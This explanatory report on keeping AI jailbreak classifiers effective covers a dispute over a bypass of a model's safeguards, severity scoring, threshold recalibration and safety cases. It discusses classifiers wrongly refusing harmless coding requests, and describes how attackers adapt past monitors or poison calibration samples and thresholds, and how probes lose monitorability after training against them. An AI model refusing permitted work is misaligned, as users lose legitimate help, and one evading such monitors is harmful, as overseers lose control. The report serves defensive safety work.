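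Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. By Anthropic's own measurement, it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

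The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and the announcement gives no result for altered versions of it. In RapidResponseBench, altered attacks got past even the best defence more often than the originals did.

### The cost to harmless requests

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The announcement doesn't say how much more often, but even a small increase can affect many users. If a fifth of the invented service's traffic were coding requests, refusing another 0.5% of them would add 10,000 refusals a day, doubling the total.

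Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, which it calls a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may therefore get answers only to requests within this margin, not to dangerous ones. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic says all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June fell within it.

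A wide margin gives the operator time to respond, because a minor bypass can act as a warning. But it also means that users have legitimate requests refused even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the uses the classifiers should allow, so the extra refusals after the update are errors by the company's own standard.

### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company says it does this to research and mitigate jailbreaks, and that the rule has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

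Without stored exchanges, an operator can't find out whether anyone used a jailbreak before it was reported, what they asked for or whether they succeeded. It also loses real examples it could use to generate variants. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government's order arrived, so a 30-day record would have covered all of its public use. Neither of Anthropic's announcements mentions a search for earlier uses of the bypass.

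Such a search needs to be narrow. The invented service would accumulate 300 million exchanges in 30 days. Running the retrained classifier over all of them, with a 0.1% false refusal rate, would flag about 300,000 harmless exchanges. A search for close matches to the known attack might flag only 1 in 100,000, or 3,000 exchanges, which staff could read in about 100 hours at two minutes each. When staff find a real use of the attack, they can check the rest of that account's traffic, where the attacker may have tried other versions.

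Deleting all exchanges after 30 days loses evidence when detection is slow. If attackers have used a jailbreak for 60 days before anyone reports it, half of the evidence is gone. Keeping everything for longer would preserve it, but would further reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. A compromise is to keep exchanges beyond 30 days only if a classifier or a person has marked them as suspicious, although this loses the records of attacks that looked harmless at the time.

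### The draft severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how to describe the seriousness of a jailbreak. The industry has no agreed standard for this. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

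Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
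| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a fault that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. Raising the level for a dangerous output corrects a weakness of adding scores, since a narrow, secret technique could get a modest total even if it had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

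Capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, but it does identify what the two sides needed to determine, which was how much capability the bypass added. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, which would make the capability gain zero and the level CJS-0. The government said it gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, which would make the gain high. To resolve this, they would have had to agree on which tasks to try and which models to compare, and preferably on someone other than the developer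 to run the tests.

An operator can also use the scale to decide how quickly to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Operators should rescore a jailbreak whenever circumstances change, because a secret technique becomes far easier to obtain once someone posts it online.

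### When a response comes too late

The main objection to rapid response is that it begins only after an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed. By then the first attacker already has the harmful answer, and retraining the model doesn't change that. An attack that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger a response.

Peng and colleagues reply that this matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. If one answer can cause serious harm, rapid response alone may be inadequate. If an attacker needs a long exchange, the operator has many chances to notice and interrupt it. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, or if most people who discover jailbreaks report them.

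Suppose the operator has a 2% chance of noticing each successful use of a jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that k uses all go unnoticed is then 0.98ᵏ. An attacker who needs one answer gets it unnoticed 98% of the time. If the operator responds quickly after noticing a use, an attacker who needs 50 answers gets them all 36% of the time, and one who needs 200 gets them all less than 2% of the time.

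The calculation can also help an operator decide what to improve. If q is the chance of noticing each use, r the number of uses a day and T the number of days from noticing the attack to blocking it, then

expected uses before the block = 1/q + rT

The table compares a jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself with one that has spread online.

| | Private jailbreak, 5 uses a day | Public jailbreak, 1,000 uses a day |
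|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of noticing each use, one day to respond | 55 uses | 1,050 uses |
| Response time halved | 52.5 uses | 550 uses |
| Chance of noticing doubled | 30 uses | 1,025 uses |

Faster retraining helps a lot against the public jailbreak but hardly at all against the private one, because most uses of the private one occur before anyone notices. Sangfor's reduction in retraining time from days to hours is therefore most valuable against attacks that spread. Against a small, careful group, the operator would do better to spend the money on labelling more samples and rewarding people who report jailbreaks.

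The assumption of independence is optimistic, because an attack that escapes notice once is likely to escape again for the same reason. If the operator has no way to detect the attack, q is zero and the response never starts. To get a realistic value, the operator can have red-teamers use a new jailbreak on the live service without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many uses succeed before somebody notices.

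## Re-setting the threshold after a change

Moving the threshold is the quickest repair for a classifier that misses too many attacks or refuses too many harmless exchanges, but it can't help if the classifier no longer separates the two. In the earlier example of attackers who adapt, the mean attack score falls from 4 to 3, and the invented service catches 46 of its 100 daily attacks instead of 82. Lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.09 would let it catch 82 again, but false refusals would rise from about 10,000 to 183,000 a day, or about 4,800 more for each additional attack caught.

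Let d be the distance between the mean attack score and the mean harmless score. If the operator always sets the threshold to refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges, then

share of attacks caught = Φ(d − 3.09)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If an update adds the same amount to every score, d stays the same, and a new threshold restores both the false refusal rate and the catch. If d shrinks, no threshold can restore both.

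| Change | d | Threshold that refuses 0.1% of harmless exchanges | Attacks caught, of 100 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.09 | 82 | – |
| Protected model replaced: every score falls by 0.5 | 4 | 2.59 | 82 | Move the threshold |
| Ordinary traffic changes: mean harmless score rises to 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.39 | 73 | Move the threshold, and retrain if 73 is too few |
| Attackers adapt: mean attack score falls to 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 46 | Retrain |

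On a real system, the operator should first re-set the threshold to restore the false refusal rate, then count how many of the fixed test attacks the classifier catches. If the count is back to normal, the scores had only shifted. If it is still low, the classifier needs retraining. The AUROC is too insensitive to distinguish these cases. When d falls from 4 to 3, the AUROC drops only from 99.8% to 98.3%, while the share of attacks caught nearly halves.

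Shire and Kim tried this repair in nine tests of updated models. Re-setting the threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its 1% target every time. In seven tests, the detection rate was then close to or above its level before the update. In the other two, both involving the same update, it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% and from 71.3% to 62.6%, although the AUROC had dropped by less than 0.006.

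A lower threshold can still serve as a stopgap. While engineers retrain the classifier, the invented service could use a threshold of 2.58, which would catch 66 of the 100 adapted attacks but cause 50,000 false refusals a day.

### After a new version

An operator who has retrained the classifier or replaced the protected model can proceed as follows:

1. Score recent, representative harmless traffic with the new version and set the threshold at the chosen false refusal rate.
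2. Run the old and new versions on the same attacks and compare their misses.
3. Run both versions side by side on live traffic, with the new one in shadow deployment, and read a sample of the exchanges on which they disagree.
4. Move a small share of users to the new version and keep the old one ready.

The first step needs no new labels if the operator has stored prompts already known to be harmless. But Shire and Kim discuss a concurrent study in which re-setting the threshold restored the rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. Stored prompts are therefore best for checking whether the version has changed the scores, and recent traffic is best for choosing the new threshold.

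In a cascade, the operator sets the first stage's threshold before any later ones. The operator also needs to check the weights for combining scores. If a new probe's scores are spread twice as widely as the old one's, a fixed weight of 0.55 gives the new probe twice the influence the old one had.

Using the same attacks for both versions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version misses 180 of 1,000 attacks and the new one misses 150. With two separate samples of attacks, a gap of 30 would be only 1.8 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. With the same attacks, the operator can ignore the 120 that both versions miss and compare the 60 that only the old version misses with the 30 that only the new one misses. If the versions were equally good, these 90 would split about evenly, and the gap would have a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. A gap of 30 is then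 3.2 standard deviations. Someone should also read the 30 new misses, because they may all belong to one family of attacks.

The side-by-side run can reveal differences between the two versions even when their refusal rates are equal. If each version refuses 10,000 harmless exchanges a day and 7,000 of these are the same, the new version refuses 3,000 harmless exchanges a day that the old one would have allowed. Reading 300 exchanges that only the old version refused and 300 that only the new one refused takes about 20 hours at two minutes each.

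When the protected model changes, a side-by-side run takes more compute, because each probe needs its own model and the operator has to run a sample of prompts through both models. The models' replies will also differ, so some disagreements will come from the model rather than the classifier.

A rollback has to restore the model, the classifier and the thresholds together. If the invented service returned to its old model but kept the new threshold of 2.59, it would refuse 48,000 harmless exchanges a day. A rollback also makes the service vulnerable again to any jailbreak that the new version was built to stop, so the operator may need a temporary text pattern to catch it.

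Smaller changes can also require a new threshold. After Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on a safety dataset for only 25 steps, the probe's false positive rate in the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. A hurried safety patch to the protected model could therefore cause many false refusals.

Changing only the instructions in a prompt can make it necessary to re-set the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a question-answering system that declines to answer when it is too uncertain, with a threshold meant to keep its risk within 10%. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal prompt, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples reduced the latter to 6.7%.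 Operators should expect the same problem when they rewrite the instructions for a second-stage classifier.

### Refitting probes

Training fits a probe's weights to one model. A new model may represent harmfulness along a different direction, so the old weights would partly measure something else. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't produce a score. Shire and Kim had to leave out the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason.

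Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update, but their evidence comes from simulated noise. Tests on real models suggest that old probes often keep working when the successor was trained from the same base model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation may be into directions along which prompts hardly vary, where it has little effect on the probe.

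Refitting may still be necessary despite these results. A rotation of 30 degrees would by itself leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. On the invented service, that would lower the AUROC only from 99.8% to 99.3%, but the catch at a 0.1% false refusal rate would fall from 82 to 65. Tsatsos judged the probes by AUROC, which can't show such a loss.

Refitting the probe is therefore the right default for any new model. It takes little computation, because the operator can run the stored, labelled exchanges through the new model and train on the resulting activations. The operator should compare the refitted probe with the old one at the same false refusal rate. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting changed the AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, so on a closely related model, the old probe with a new threshold is a reasonable substitute until the refitted one is ready.

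Shortcuts that keep the old probe and threshold did worse. Shire and Kim's probes standardise each activation by subtracting its average over the training prompts, half of which were harmful, and dividing by its standard deviation. When Shire and Kim recomputed the average and standard deviation on traffic that was 99% harmless, the false positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target, because the new average lay much closer to the harmless prompts and this raised their scores. They also tried two kinds of map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. With one of them, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

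Old probes are especially unreliable when developers have used the probes' scores to train the new model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Re-setting the threshold on harmless prompts would not reveal this, so the operator needs labelled harmful exchanges from the new model. The operator should also count misses separately for each kind of harm. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of a single category without triggering either of two general checks. A set of labelled prompts from each category revealed the reduction.

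### Automatic adjustment by conformal prediction

After a monitor raises an alarm, software could adjust the decision rule without waiting for people to label new traffic. Conformal prediction is one way to do this. In its simplest form, the operator scores n harmless exchanges, chooses an acceptable false refusal rate ε, and sets the threshold at the kth smallest score, where

k = (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up

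With 9,999 exchanges and an ε of 0.1%, k is 9,990, so nine scores lie above the threshold. The rule assumes exchangeability, which means a new harmless exchange is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 possible ranks. Under this assumption, the new exchange has at most a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples and doesn't limit missed attacks.

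Leong used a version with two labels, harmless and harmful. For each calibration prompt, the software subtracts the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label from 1, then takes the 90% quantile of the results. For a new prompt, it does the same subtraction for each label and keeps those whose result is no higher than that quantile. If exactly one label remains, that is the verdict, and if both or neither remain, the classifier abstains. The target coverage, meaning the share of prompts whose true label is among those kept, was 90%.

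When traffic changes, the old quantile no longer gives the intended coverage. Reweighting tries to correct this by counting each calibration prompt according to how common its kind has become:

weight = share of new traffic / share of old traffic

If coding questions rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, each coding question in the calibration sample gets a weight of 3 and every other prompt gets a weight of 0.78. The software then takes the quantile of the weighted sample.

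*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of model graders, sets out the two assumptions behind reweighting. The same input must keep the same label, and the old data must include every kind of input found in the new data. A new jailbreak breaks the second assumption because reweighting can't make up for examples missing from the calibration sample. Replacing the protected model can break the first assumption for a classifier that reads only prompts, because a prompt the old model couldn't answer may now get a harmful reply.

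Leong tested reweighting on four classifiers. The table, derived from the paper's results, shows coverage before and after a switch from harmless prompts to real jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Before the switch | After it | After reweighting | After reweighting in 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | – |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | – |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 54% | 56% | 88.5% |
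| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 89.5% |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the reweighting had failed without warning. To estimate the weights, Leong trained another model to tell old prompts from new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 numbers to represent each prompt. With so many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, the model separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration prompt therefore seemed to have almost no match in the new traffic and received the minimum allowed weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they contained no information about the change.

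The software raised no error, and a common check would have been misleading. That check, the effective sample size (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted examples the sample is equivalent to. It was about 300 out of 300, which is usually a good sign but here meant that the weighting had no effect. Operators should therefore also count how many weights are at the minimum.

Leong then reduced each prompt to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which prompts vary most. Coverage rose by 33 percentage points from 55.5% for Llama Guard, and by 20.5 points from 69% for ShieldGemma. The collapse returned for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers and for both models with 128. Even the successful Llama Guard result had an effective sample size of only 20, so about two examples determined its 90% quantile.

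These gains are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the switch were harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the traffic, which violates an assumption of the method. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained, and a classifier that kept both labels for every prompt would reach 100% coverage without deciding anything. Leong describes the method as a heuristic with no guarantee, because the weights are rough estimates and the calculation departs from the proven version. Leong measured the improvement in coverage from using 32 numbers only for the switch to real jailbreaks. An operator could use this kind of adjustment to send more exchanges to a second check, but not as the only basis for blocking them.

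*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* uses conformal prediction in that more cautious way. It compares each attack prompt with every known type of attack and calculates the share of known examples that are at least as unusual. If no known type explains the last ten prompts for three steps in a row, the system sends every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. With this monitor or a related one added, two existing defences escalated another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. The method assumes that the stream contains only attack prompts, so a service with one attack per 100,000 exchanges would first have to pick them out of its traffic.

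### Calibrating the probabilities of guard models

Some safeguard classifiers report a probability of harm, but a threshold of 90% doesn't mean the same thing in every version. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on seven held-out test sets. The gap was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7 for its successor, Llama Guard 4. Among the other existing models, it ranged from 11.8 to 25.8 points.

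Recent methods can do much better on familiar data. *ProbGuard* (2026) reports gaps of 0.7 to 2.8 points for three models on PKU, a dataset also used in its training. Unfamiliar data remain difficult. *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimates whether a safeguard's decision is correct, and its best-calibrated combination of models had a gap of 20.6 points across 13 held-out datasets.

Platt scaling, a common correction, passes each score s through the formula

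p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b come from labelled examples. When a is positive, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the exchanges, so it can't recover lost separation. A threshold set by quantile needs no such correction. Scaling is still useful when a cascade combines scores from different classifiers.

A service whose customers choose their own thresholds can also convert each score into the share of harmless exchanges that score at least as high. Shire and Kim describe a similar method by Berlin, who refits this conversion at every release of a security detector. A customer's threshold of 0.1% then still flags about 0.1% of harmless exchanges after each release, and only the provider has to recalibrate.

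### Thresholds by topic or user

A single threshold can meet its overall target and still treat some users badly. If a service refuses 5% of harmless exchanges on a subject that makes up 2% of its traffic, and none on other subjects, its overall false-refusal rate is 0.1%. The DeBERTa classifier in Leong's study scored 62% of harmless creative-writing prompts as unsafe. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a similar problem with a probe for memorised text. The probe's threshold was meant to flag 10% of positions, but it flagged between 3.8% and 12.7% depending on the kind of text.

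Updates can also affect one kind of prompt much more than the rest. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false positive rate rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged safe prompts containing alarming words 2.2 times as often.

A separate threshold for a topic helps if the topic raises the scores of both attacks and harmless exchanges. Suppose a tenth of the invented service's traffic consists of security questions, and the harmless ones score 1 on average instead of 0. At a threshold of 3.09, the service would wrongly refuse 18,300 of them a day. Raising the threshold for this topic to 4.09 would reduce that to 1,000. If attacks phrased as security questions also score 1 higher than other attacks, the service would still catch 82% of them. If they score no higher, it would catch only 46%, and attackers would have good reason to phrase their requests this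 way.

Thresholds can also differ by type of user. Verified security researchers send many legitimate requests that look alarming, so a higher threshold for them can prevent many refusals. But an attacker who steals or buys one of their accounts gets the higher threshold too. A sensible compromise is to raise the threshold only for the subjects a user needs.

Each extra threshold needs its own calibration sample. If an operator sets 20 thresholds with only ten scores above each, there is a 64% chance that at least one true rate lies outside its 95% interval. Topics with too little traffic should keep the general threshold.

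### Moving the threshold too often

Adjusting the threshold frequently can make a stable system worse. If the invented service re-set its threshold every day using 10,000 harmless exchanges, sampling error alone would change the number of false refusals by thousands from one day to the next.

A real shift can be hard to tell from this kind of noise. Shire and Kim set a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts, and the false positive rate moved clearly beyond its pre-update variation in only two of seven updates. At 5%, where more scores lie above the threshold, it did so in six of the seven.

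Attackers can also manipulate thresholds that automatically follow live traffic. Suppose the invented service keeps its flag rate at 0.1%, and someone sends it 10,000 crude attacks a day with a mean score of 6. Those attacks would use up nearly all the permitted blocks and raise the threshold to about 4.07, so the service would catch only 47 of its usual 100 attacks. Shire and Kim found a similar weakness in stored calibration samples. With a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, about ten prompts lie above the threshold. When they replaced ten prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of attacks.

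An operator can avoid most needless changes by deciding in advance how large a deviation justifies one. If a weekly sample is expected to have 100 harmless scores above the threshold, chance alone will usually keep the count between 80 and 120. Re-setting the threshold only when the count falls below 70 or rises above 130 would cause a needless change less than once every five years. A new version of the model or classifier should trigger a check whatever the weekly count.

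## Deciding when a defence is no longer good enough

Too many attacks may still get through after an operator has moved the threshold and retrained the classifier. The operator must then choose between another repair and withdrawing the model from some or all users. That choice is hard to make well during an incident, with customers complaining and revenue at stake, so the operator should write down beforehand what the defence has to achieve, what evidence would show that it does, which findings would invalidate that evidence, and what the operator will do if they arise.

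The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State the requirement, including which attackers it covers and what it assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-team results, and have outside parties collect or check it.
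4. Plan regular reassessment after deployment, using better methods as they appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

A developer with excellent test results but no plan to repeat the tests would fail, because new jailbreaks can make the results out of date. The institute also encourages developers to let outsiders criticise the justification and to publish it, redacted if necessary.

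The institute gives an example of a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Every classifier misses something, so no operator can meet this requirement literally, and the operator needs a numerical threshold. One way to set it is to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the parts of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds.

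### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. The attacker in its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Testers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each tester has after each hour of work. Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban. This gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r answers. If a novice can use Q answers a day,

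chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days, with safeguards = chance after r/Q days, without them

The safeguards therefore delay the novice's progress but don't otherwise change it. With a for the number of attempts a year and D for the damage from each success,

added risk = aD × (average chance with the safeguarded assistant − average chance with no assistant)

where the averages run over how long novices are willing to keep trying. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected one, evidently by mistake.)

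As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten novices a year each work for 60 eight-hour days and can use four answers a day. With an unprotected assistant, each novice's chance of success grows with the square of the number of days worked and reaches 10% on day 60. With no assistant, it is 0.1%.

| Effect of the safeguards | Progress after 60 days, in days of unhindered work | Chance of success | Added successes a year |
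|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10% | 0.99 |
| Each answer takes two hours of evasion | 30 | 2.5% | 0.24 |
| A universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and keeps working | 55 | 8.4% | 0.83 |
| A universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and works for one day, and so does each replacement | 10 | 0.28% | 0.018 |

If a jailbreak keeps working, a 40-hour search removes only a sixth of the risk, because the novice has to find the jailbreak only once. Even a 100-hour search would leave 0.62 added successes a year. Blocking each jailbreak after a day's use reduces the risk far more, provided the operator notices it that quickly. Search time still matters. If each jailbreak took seven hours to find, about as long as the UK institute's experts needed on one system, blocking each after a day's use would leave 0.27 added successes, though a novice would presumably be slower.

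Most of the model's inputs are guesses. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long novices persist and how often they would succeed unaided. Capability tests help to estimate what an unprotected assistant would add, and only the evasion times come directly from red-teaming. If the example had 30 novices a year instead of ten, and an unprotected assistant gave them a 30% chance of success on day 60, the last row of the table would rise twelvefold to 0.22. Red-teaming would not reveal that either estimate was wrong. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and recommend cautious inputs, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

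An operator can still use the arithmetic to set a testable requirement. If the invented service accepts 0.02 added successes a year, a universal jailbreak must take about 40 hours to find, and staff must block it within a day of its first use. By the rule of three, testers can support the 40-hour figure by working for 120 hours without finding one. If they work for 300 hours, they can find two and still show with 95% confidence that the average time to find one is above 40 hours. If they find three, the lower limit drops to 39 hours, which is just below the requirement.

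### Keeping the estimate current

In the example safety case, testing continues for as long as the model is in use. Testers can search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as a novice could. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a bounty programme as another source of up-to-date results. The developer updates its forecast with the new evasion times. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

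Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. They check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to exploit the jailbreak. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which is optimistic if the jailbreak spreads online. A month would be far too long for harm that an attacker could cause within days.

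### Findings that cancel the evidence

Each claim in a safety case needs a finding that would overturn it. The triggers below are suggestions for the invented service.

| Finding | Evidence it cancels | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 70 or more than 130 harmless scores above the threshold in the weekly sample | The false refusal rate | Re-set the threshold |
| A new protected model or classifier is ready | Earlier miss rates and search times, for the new version | Keep the old version in service until testers have repeated the tests |
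| Testers find a third universal jailbreak in a 300-hour round | The 40-hour search time | Lower the threshold and send flagged requests to a weaker model; restrict access if a retest within a month also fails |
| Staff take more than a day to notice and block a test jailbreak | The one-day repair | Limit the affected subject to verified users until staff pass a second test |
| Specialists conclude that a few answers are enough to cause severe harm | The whole case, which assumes weeks of work | Restrict access at once, or withdraw the model if the operator can't isolate the subject |

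Evidence that a defence works should also have an expiry date. If nobody has repeated a test by then, the operator should act as if the defence had failed it, because otherwise the easiest way to keep a model on sale would be to stop testing it.

Lowering the classifier's threshold is quick, but it means many more users have harmless requests refused. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, gives those users a slightly worse answer instead of none. The weaker model must meet the requirement without the classifier's help. Attacks that score below the threshold still reach the stronger model.

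The operator can also change the model's instructions while engineers prepare a repair. Anthropic (2026) lists this step in the history of its safety policy, as part of a non-binding plan from October 2024. If these measures fail, the operator can limit a subject to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as virologists at universities. Withdrawal also stops every legitimate use, so it makes sense only when the operator can't separate the dangerous uses from the rest.

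### What companies and the EU require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. They also include red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, the subject of the dispute over Fable 5.

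The promise about classifiers sets a low standard, because testers later found ways past the first system. The promise is also hard to verify unless Anthropic keeps that system running and attacks both versions under the same conditions. The main text doesn't say how often red-team rounds must happen, but it requires a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses how effective the safeguards are. Anthropic also says it can't make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

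Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not specify a level of jailbreak risk at which the company must withdraw a model. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delays in some circumstances that depend on its competitors, and writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in others.

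The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (10 July 2025) covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Signatories recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" how well their mitigations work. The chapter does not apply to AI systems, so it does not cover a company that only builds a chat service on another provider's model. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

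The code is voluntary, but the EU's underlying rules for these models are law. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories must also decide in advance what will trigger an evaluation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they carry out a full risk assessment before release and again before updating their report on the model, with lighter evaluations in between. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has written an example framework for signatories in which a developer compares the remaining risk with preset tiers, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the result is acceptable.

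### A year's plan for the invented service

The plan below assumes $100 an hour for all staff, two minutes per label, ten minutes per complaint and $150 of computing per retraining. It also assumes that one wrongful refusal in 1,000 leads to a complaint. All the costs are invented.

| Item | Amount in a year | Cost | Failure it is best at revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets, run weekly and after changes | 208 hours | $20,800 | Shifted scores or broken software |
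| Human red-teaming | Two rounds of 300 hours | $60,000 | New attacks that score like harmless exchanges |
| Labels on a random sample of passed exchanges | 36,000 labels | $120,000 | A jailbreak in mass use |
| Labels on a random sample of blocked exchanges | 26,000 labels | $86,700 | Excessive refusals on particular subjects |
| Monthly retraining and release checks | 12 rounds of 22 hours | $28,200 | Faults in the new version |
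| Answering complaints about refusals | 3,650 complaints | $60,800 | Harmless new uses that the classifier refuses |
| Unannounced tests of the monitoring staff | Two tests of 40 hours | $8,000 | Slow detection and repair |
| Total | 3,827 hours, plus computing | $384,500 | |

Reviewing randomly chosen passed exchanges is the most expensive item and provides the least information about missed attacks. If reviewers found no attacks in 36,000 of these exchanges, they still couldn't rule out as many as 830 missed attacks a day, when the true number is 18. A monthly batch of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing an attack only if about 10,000 a day were getting through. Halving spending on this review would pay for two more red-team rounds and shorten the longest gap between rounds from six months to three. A 300-hour round has a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak if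 the average search takes 100 hours.

Labels on blocked exchanges mainly show which harmless requests the service refuses, but a fall in the number of attacks among them can also suggest that attackers have adapted. If the service went from blocking 82 attacks a day to 46, reviewers would expect to find 30 attacks in a quarter's labels instead of 53. That drop is large enough to notice, but it could also mean that some attackers had given up. A red-team round would help to show which explanation was right.

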